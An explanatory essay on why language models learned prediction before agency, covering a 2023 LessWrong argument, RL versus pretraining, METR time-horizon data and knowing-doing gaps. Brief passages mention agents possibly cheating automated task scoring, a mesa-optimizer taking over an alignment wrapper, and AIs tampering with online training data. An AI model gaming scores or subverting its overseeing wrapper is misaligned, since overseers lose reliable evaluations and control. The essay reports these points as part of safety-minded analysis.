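# Prediction and agency in language models: why one came first, and whether agency can be learned from internet data or self-play

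## The 2023 argument and the two kinds of training it compares

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An LLM acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining teaches extrapolation, or prediction, which means continuing a text or other record the way its source would have continued it. Agency is competence at reaching a goal through a sequence of actions, where the result of each action affects what the next one should be. For example, a program that reliably gets refunds from airlines has some agency. The term doesn't imply consciousness or moral status.

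A system can be good at prediction without being good at agency. For example, it may explain very well how to contest a parking fine but fail to complete the council's web form. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, suggested why prediction had arrived before agency and what might change that. The suggestion is five hedged sentences long, but most of its claims can be tested against later evidence.

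### The comment and the proposal behind it

The comment appeared under *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, which the LessWrong user cousin_it posted on 25 March 2023 as a sequel to the previous day's *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?* The earlier post was about AIs that learn to extrapolate a dataset, such as LLMs. In it, cousin_it asked whether the choice of dataset alone could align such an AI, which roughly means making it act well by human standards. The dataset's extrapolations would have to lead to good outcomes even when a bad actor was prompting the AI.

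cousin_it concluded that the answer was probably no. If the data include instructions for a nuclear weapon, a bad actor can ask for them. Even if the data show the AI giving out the instructions only in one justified case, to someone trying to stop an asteroid, a bad actor can type the opening of that scene and let the model continue it. A pure extrapolator can't tell who is asking or why, and cousin_it saw no way to give it that ability through the data.

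So something outside the predictor has to do the judging. The sequel proposed wrapping a second, smaller AI around the LLM and training only the small one for alignment. This wrapper would handle every interaction with the world and decide when and how to call the LLM, which would do most of the thinking. The wrapper would not need complete knowledge of human values, because it could get that knowledge by prompting the LLM. cousin_it hoped that, with the LLM to rely on, the wrapper would never become very intelligent itself. cousin_it's answer to how the wrapper would be trained in the first place began with "I don't know." The post also conceded that a process inside the LLM with goals of its own (a "mesa-optimizer") might take over the wrapper.

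The argument about agency addresses that gap in the proposal. The design separates prediction from agency, and in 2023 developers had a well-tested method only for prediction. The comment about lag is in effect a theory of why they lacked one for agency.

One reader objected that the wrapper would fail once the system's actions had effects too complex for humans to judge. The discussion then turned to the first AIs able to build their own successors. One participant argued that these AIs need not be smarter than people, unless agency lagged behind intelligence as it already lagged behind encyclopedic knowledge. The commenter replied that agency does seem to lag behind extrapolation, probably for two reasons. Extrapolation gets more investment, and agency might require a lot of real-world training, which is slow, while a model can learn extrapolation from internet datasets.

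This argument would no longer hold if somebody found a way to train agency on internet datasets too, or through self-play, and the skill carried over to the real world. In self-play, copies of a model supply its opponents, partners or tasks, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. The commenter would be "pretty scared" by such an invention but had not heard of one. The commenter also guessed that the first agent AIs might be few.

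### One trip, as a text and as a task

Suppose someone in Lisbon has to be in Vienna by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and has 400 euros for a flight and a room for Monday night.

An LLM's training data might include a blog post by someone who made the same trip. The post says that she took the Monday afternoon flight, then names the hotel she picked. When the model reaches the hotel, it is trained to give high probability to the words she wrote next. If she picked an overpriced place an hour from the centre, that place is the correct prediction. The model's output doesn't change the blog post, and no one travels as a result of it.

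An assistant can also be given the trip as a task to complete. It sees a page of search results and has to choose what to click. It finds a flight for 180 euros, but books a non-refundable room for 160 euros first, and when it returns to the flight, the fare has risen by 90 euros. The trip is now over budget. The assistant has to decide whether to try another airport, ask the hotel for a refund or ask the traveller for 30 euros more, and it faces that choice only because of what it did a few clicks earlier.

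Researchers have standard names for the parts of this second scene. The airline and hotel sites, the traveller's inbox and her bank make up the environment, which is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the assistant has observed so far to its next action. A trajectory is the record of one whole attempt, from the first search to a confirmation email or a dead end. The reward is the score an attempt receives in training, such as 1 if the traveller ends up with a valid ticket and a room within budget, and 0 if she does not. This is a verifiable reward because a program could check the bookings against the requirements without relying on anyone's opinion.

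### What each kind of training optimises

Pretraining has a compact form. Given a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, developers adjust the network to make this sum as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came at position t, given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the blogger's next word a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). A probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, and certainty adds nothing. Over a large body of text, a model gets the lowest total by matching how often each continuation occurs in the sources. If seven in ten such travellers take the afternoon flight, the ideal predictor gives that flight a probability of 70 per cent, whether or not taking it is wise.

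In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, something scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The quantity to maximise is an average:

J = E[R(τ)], where the policy π produces τ

τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward, and E stands for the average over all the trajectories that this policy might produce in this environment. How probable a given trajectory is depends on two things multiplied together: the chance that the policy takes each action, given everything before it, and the chance that the environment answers as it did. The simplest way to improve J is to follow its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network raise it fastest:

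∇J = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything the assistant had seen and done up to then. The expression ∇ log π is an old acquaintance. Pretraining pushes on the same kind of quantity, the log-probability of the next item, except that a human writer supplied the item and every item counts the same. When the model is an LLM, whose actions are themselves text, RL in this simple form amounts to next-token training on the model's own output, with each attempt weighted by how well it turned out.

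The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because adjusting the network does not change how an airline's site behaves. Computing the gradient therefore does not require an equation for the site's behavior, but it does require running the site, or a good enough copy of it, to get the trajectories that go into the average.

Pretraining data do not depend on the model being trained. The blog post existed before training began, a bad model and a good one can learn from the same copy, and next year's model can use it again. In RL, the model generates its own data. An assistant that always pays for the hotel before the flight produces only hotel-first trajectories and learns nothing about the alternative. Once training has changed its habits, the old trajectories no longer reflect how it behaves, and it has to generate new ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, a batch in which every attempt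 fails teaches the model nothing, because every term in the average is zero. In pretraining, each token of each text yields a correction, however poor the model is.

A commenter under *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?* described the same distinction as one between offline and online learning. In offline learning, people give the AI batches of data and control what is in them, while in online learning the AI picks its own data points and people can at most reward or punish it. The commenter classed nearly all human learning as online, and considered offline learning safer because an AI cannot tamper with data that humans have already fixed. Another reader objected that attackers often break into web servers through simple, well-understood interfaces. *Foom & Doom 2*, a later essay on technical alignment, also treats pretraining as safer than RL.

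The 2023 argument conflates two differences between the kinds of training. One is whether the model is trained to match a record or to earn a reward. The other is where the data come from. All four combinations of target and data source exist.

| | Data fixed in advance | Data that the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Match a record** | Pretraining; imitation learning | Training on the model's own successful attempts |
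| **Earn a reward** | RL from recorded, scored trajectories | Ordinary RL; self-play |

Imitation learning, the important entry for what follows, trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did, using recorded trajectories. For example, a model could be trained on ten thousand bookings by human travel agents, with their clicks replacing the words in the pretraining formula. The resulting policy can act, although it never acted during training. The commenter compared pretraining with ordinary RL in the world, which are in opposite corners of the table. Learning agency from internet data would mean learning it with a method in the left-hand column. Self-play stays in the bottom right corner, but makes experience easier to gather by generating it in a computer instead of the real world.

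Both kinds of training raise the question of transfer, which is improvement on tasks or in environments that were not part of the training. If practice on one airline's site also makes the assistant better at using a railway's site it has never seen, the skill has transferred. Neither formula above measures this, because L measures fit to the training text and J measures success in the training environment. Another commenter on the earlier post said that predictive models with similarly low loss on their training data can still behave in many different ways on real inputs. Researchers therefore have to measure transfer separately, in environments where the model did not train.

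### Four claims that can fail separately

The comment makes four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The 2023 argument's simplest claim is that agency lags behind prediction. This lag can't be measured directly because prediction and agency have no common unit. A loss of 2.1 per token, for example, can't be compared with a 40 per cent success rate at booking trips. Any measurement has to use a proxy. A tester can check whether the same model states the right action more often than it takes it, or compare the dates at which models reached human level on exam questions and on long tasks. These two methods could give different answers.

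The commenter also attributes the gap to investment. If that is the main cause, the gap should narrow as money moves into training agents, with no new idea required. But investment is hard to separate from the commenter's other reason, the cost of experience in the world. Companies tend to spend where a dollar buys the most improvement, so if experience is expensive and internet text is cheap, we would expect them to spend less on training agents. The difference in investment might therefore be a result of the cost of experience rather than a separate cause of the gap. The commenter lists both reasons but does not weigh them against each other.

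The commenter's most substantial claim is the one about real-world experience, which they qualified with "might". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends a firmer version in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks AI systems can learn to handle edge cases, but that progress will be limited because they will often have to learn within real organisations doing real tasks. An assistant that books trips like the one to Vienna will eventually meet a passport whose name does not match the ticket, or a hotel that confirms only by telephone. If it learns on the job, it meets such cases only as fast as people travel. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the assistant needs and how much time and money each one takes. An assistant that has already read a million travel blogs may need far fewer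 attempts than one that starts from nothing, so the time and money needed to learn to act depend partly on how good the predictor is.

The last claim is that skills learned from a cheap substitute for real-world experience don't carry over to the real world. The commenter presented this as an observation about March 2023, and a single good counterexample would overturn it. That would have to be a system that is cheap to train, shows agency and works outside its training environment. AlphaZero had met the first two conditions, but only in board games. The claim could also weaken gradually. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra describes the working assumption that a travel-booking product needs a lot of training on travel booking, and asks what happens if more capable models get better at transferring skill from domains where data are easy to collect. The commenter who favoured offline learning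 thought something like this was already true in 2023, and held that capabilities learned from fixed data generalise really well once a model goes online. If so, Narayanan could be right that real-world experience is expensive, but the expense would not hold agents back for long because they would need so little of it.

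## How far acting has lagged behind predicting, 2023 to 2026

The evidence in March 2023 fitted well with the commenter's first claim, that agency lagged behind prediction. GPT-4, released that month, scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law where random guessing scores 25 per cent. But it could complete only those programming tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports both figures in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

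GPT-4 was much worse than people at using websites. In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop and a discussion forum, and gave agents tasks to complete on them. Their best GPT-4 agent completed about 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 78 per cent for people.

The four-minute figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Two years after GPT-4, METR's researchers wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best models were far better than humans at predicting text and beat experts on most exam-style problems, but still could not carry out substantial projects alone or even do the work of a remote executive assistant. They thought agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

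### How METR computes a time horizon

METR wanted to compare models of very different ability on one scale, and chose the time a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

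METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. A program scores the attempts, and human reviewers check any in which the agent may have cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

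P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR fits h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with an h of one hour and a β of 0.6 has a 77 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is only 12 minutes.

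A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The time horizon is also an average over uneven results. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

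### From four minutes to twelve hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, and the last comes from Lee. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months.

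The pace seems to have quickened. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the enlarged task set, it estimated that this length doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure. Their update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set.

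Even METR's staff found the pace hard to predict. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would rise from about five hours, set by Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours in February. Cotra discusses the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000,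 and METR would have to find a programmer who was free for a month.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

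*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that the steady exponential is nearly built into the method. METR assumes a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time, so each additional task that a new model solves raises the horizon by a roughly constant factor. This is a fair reason not to read much into how straight the line is. But the method can't produce growth by itself, because a model that solved no new tasks would have the same horizon as the previous one.

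### Freelance projects, unfamiliar games and research work

Three other measures of action differ from METR's in design.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. At launch, human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects. By then GPT-5 had a horizon of more than three hours on METR's software tasks.

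ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar rules. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. This score and the 2.5 per cent on freelance projects both predate the best models of December 2026, so they show only how models performed when each test was released.

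Scores on agent tests also depend on the software that connects a model to its environment, so they don't measure the model's agency alone. When METR ran the same tasks on two such systems, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the older one. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on the older system and 6 minutes on the newer one.

The third measure comes from real work at a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help from the staff who had assigned them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

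The rates depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more rates from the same data, 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building environments in which to train or test models. These two rates resemble the commenter's distinction. An agent can answer a technical question largely from what it has read, but when it builds an environment, it has to get the environment running and deal with whatever breaks. Monitoring does not fit this pattern, because it had the highest rate of all and is not a matter of recalling text.

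OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid delegating tasks that agents do badly.

### Are the tests too clean?

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, as its researchers pointed out in the original paper. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this and other flaws make the results almost meaningless. He repeats the researchers' list of five differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks require the agent to economise on a limited resource, few punish a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. The trip to Vienna differs from METR's tasks in several of these ways, since the fare rose while the assistant was busy elsewhere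 and the room was non-refundable.

METR's researchers also rated their tasks for messiness, and none of the models they tested succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

He also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates that only about three of them completed each task. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's set, also have public solutions that models may have seen in training.

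METR accepts much of this criticism. On its methods page, it calls the tasks much "cleaner" than economically valuable work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a contractor, because someone who knows the project would be faster. METR mainly defends the trend. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond the original tasks and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

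The reanalysis supports METR's trend against the objection about human times. If everyone who was timed was too slow by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected. The objection about leaked solutions is harder to dismiss, because newer models may have seen more of them. Witkin's 30 per cent figure for the messier tasks describes models from early 2025 and earlier, and a lot has changed since.

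In the more recent *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart to the newest models gives figures 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Naam expected some difference because METR's testers lacked the context that an insider has, but he thinks this explains at most a tenfold gap. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

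OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If success at OpenAI follows the same kind of logistic curve as METR's, and tasks sit in the middle of their brackets, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. Models had passed two hours on METR's tasks by August 2025, so real work at OpenAI was about a year behind. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve is fitted to just two points, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the data. Still, the estimates suggest that over those seven months agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, which may help explain why Naam and METR reach such different conclusions about the same agents.

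Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look the same, because its 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this similarity extends from METR's tasks to real work.

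### Why the gap has no single size

Prediction and agency have no common unit, so we can't say that agency was three years behind in 2023 and is one year behind now. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI research has no interval scale of ability, meaning one on which each added point represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can rank models, because a higher score usually means a better model, but a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

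METR gets around part of the problem by measuring how long tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this lets researchers put very easy and very hard tests on a common axis. The method works poorly for prediction, because models are already far better than people at guessing the next word, and no amount of extra time would let a person match them. Exams pose a similar difficulty, since someone who has never studied genetics won't answer a genetics question by thinking about it for eight hours.

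Comparing dates avoids the need for a common unit, but the length of the lag depends on which tests one picks. GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on MMLU in March 2023. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to around 93 per cent, and every leading model since 2024 has scored between 88 and 93. Agents reached day-long software tasks only in 2026, which would make the lag about three years. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the best model scored only 13.4 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025, and Lee gives the record in April 2026 as 44.7 per cent. By then Opus 4.6 could already do half-day programming tasks, so on this pair of tests it isn't clear that agency was behind at all.

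Exam scores also have a maximum. Once exam results can't rise further, agent results will catch up and the gap will appear to close, even if the models' knowledge is still growing quickly. Comparing agents' results on different kinds of task is safer.

### Where agents have caught up

Agents have gained most where a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately pursued these fields, and automatic checking makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's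 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

Models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment or feedback comes slowly. In one such task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they saw improvement over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

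Grading an argument is hardly agency in the sense used here, because it is a single-step text task and nothing in the world responds. Models' weakness at such judgments therefore doesn't fit neatly into the commenter's division between predicting and acting. Models still do badly at some single-step tasks that can be checked only by a good judge's opinion, even though agents now do well at some long sequences of actions whose outcome a program can check.

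Long, open-ended work combines both difficulties. In July 2026 METR tried to measure how well agents do it with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human give equal value for money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent improvement cost $2,500. Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so above that budget people gave better value than any of the models. Those models are already some way behind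 the best of December 2026.

Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. They told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from people. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions together with an agent, and one credited the agent with important ideas. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle to plan experiments, and their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

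Agents can also misjudge what the task is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Benchmarks mostly hide this weakness because they specify the goal in advance. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish, partly because someone competent has to read every answer.

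## Why a model that predicts well can act badly

Comparing exam scores with agent scores can't explain why an agent fails, because the agent may lack knowledge that its task requires. Researchers get closer by testing both what a model knows and what it does when faced with the same decision. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model can state the right action and how often it takes that action. A good predictor can also fail because small errors add up over a long task, or because it treats its own past actions as evidence about the world.

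### Stating the right action and taking another

In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to use some presses to find out which button is best, and those presses may give low rewards.

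A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this well. It gives each button i the value

average reward of i so far + c · √(ln t / nᵢ)

where t is the number of presses so far, nᵢ is how many of them went to button i, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. UCB always presses the button with the highest value, and tries every button once before repeating any.

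The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the values and act on them. They counted the model as "knowing" if its calculation put the right button on top. For "doing", they called a press optimal if it went to that button, and greedy if it went to the best of the buttons already tried. The calculation was correct 87 per cent of the time. Yet even after a correct calculation, the model made the greedy choice in 58 per cent of cases and the optimal one in 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent.)

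The model had worked out which button to press and then pressed another, so it was failing to act on what it knew. With ten buttons, it also explored too little, leaving about a third of them untried after 50 presses. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information once it had it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap in a model's internal activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small grid, picking up a key and unlocking a door on the way, and saw the whole map at every step. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its activations. They treated the result as the model's belief. From its moves they also inferred how much it valued being in each state.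 The belief-action gap is the value that a move gives up:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move taken)

Both expectations use the model's own estimated belief and values, so a gap of zero means that it acted consistently with them.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning did not narrow the gap by giving the model a more precise representation of the grid. On states the probes had not been trained on, they identified the exact cell 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent after. In three cases the researchers examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked.

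The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values were poor at predicting moves. They predicted 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, while guessing among four directions would give 25 per cent. A more direct experiment added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first choice, and switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even if it had been at least 95 per cent sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice in under 10 per cent of cases. The written reasoning therefore strongly influences the action, whether or not the reasoning is right.

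### Reading correctly and choosing wrongly

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, compared what models know with what they do on more realistic tasks. They tested 17 systems that pick an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 as a reasoning model for comparison. The 19,663 situations came from settings such as household simulators, customer service, web navigation and programming. In each situation, the researchers asked the model what to do next and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1, one of the six, had the highest share.

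This figure is less striking than it seems, because GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94 per cent of situations. If misreading had no effect on its choices, 94 per cent of its errors would have followed a correct reading. It actually chose wrongly about 10 per cent of the time after a correct reading and 30 per cent of the time after a misreading. The researchers also calculated the consequences of moves exactly in three simulators, and found that between 34 and 96 per cent of the moves they had marked wrong after a correct reading were as good as the official answer.

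A controlled experiment gives better evidence of a gap. The researchers generated 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of rules determined the right action, and scattered the relevant facts through a history of events. JEV, a commercial system, answered questions about these facts almost perfectly. When given only a list of the facts, it also chose the right action every time. But when it had to find the facts in the history and apply the rules in a single step, it was right 79 per cent of the time. Adding its earlier answers to the prompt raised this to 97 per cent, and a short program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6 per cent.

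JEV had both abilities but often failed to combine them in one pass. Software around the model can easily fix this kind of failure if someone can write down the rules. Household tasks have no such rules. On those tasks, giving JEV extra facts raised its accuracy by less than six points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16. It mostly lacked a plan, and in 37 per cent of its errors it could name the right sub-goal when asked but didn't pursue it.

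These experiments score single decisions, so they don't show how much the gap hurts performance over a long task. An agent that runs a shop may lose money because it failed to notice a change in demand, or because it noticed and still placed the wrong order. Deb and Krishnan (2026) point out in *STOCKTAKE* that comparing the agent with an all-knowing player can't separate these two causes, because part of the difference comes from facts the agent had no way to learn. They instead compare agents with a statistical policy that receives the same observations.

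### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent. In general, if each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps the agent can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

By this formula, an agent has even odds of completing a task of 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability per step, and one of 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide large improvements. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look trivial on an exam, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same odds. Long tasks need far higher reliability than single answers do, so agency could lag behind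 prediction even if both depended on the same ability.

The formula holds only if every mistake ruins the task. If the agent still errs on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then back to 90 per cent.

The environment also affects how many mistakes an agent can repair. An assistant booking the trip to Vienna can go back if it clicks on the wrong flight, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable room. Mistakes are easier to repair in programming, because a failed test reveals them and the agent can usually restore the old code.

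The formula also assumes that the risk is the same at every step. If it were, the task length that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of the length it completes half the time. For OpenAI's agents in October 2026, the ratio was about an eighth, based on the rough estimates given earlier. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

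Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, it is given one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. When it answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. A model that was 99 per cent accurate on every turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake 86 per cent of the time.

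Accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the history or its content was responsible, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, some of them wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that next-token training teaches a model to continue a record in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

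### What copying an expert can guarantee

Researchers in imitation learning had studied accumulating error long before LLMs. A model trained to copy an expert's recorded actions learns only from situations the expert got into. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer back.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 how much damage this can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in a situation typical of the expert. Then

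cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

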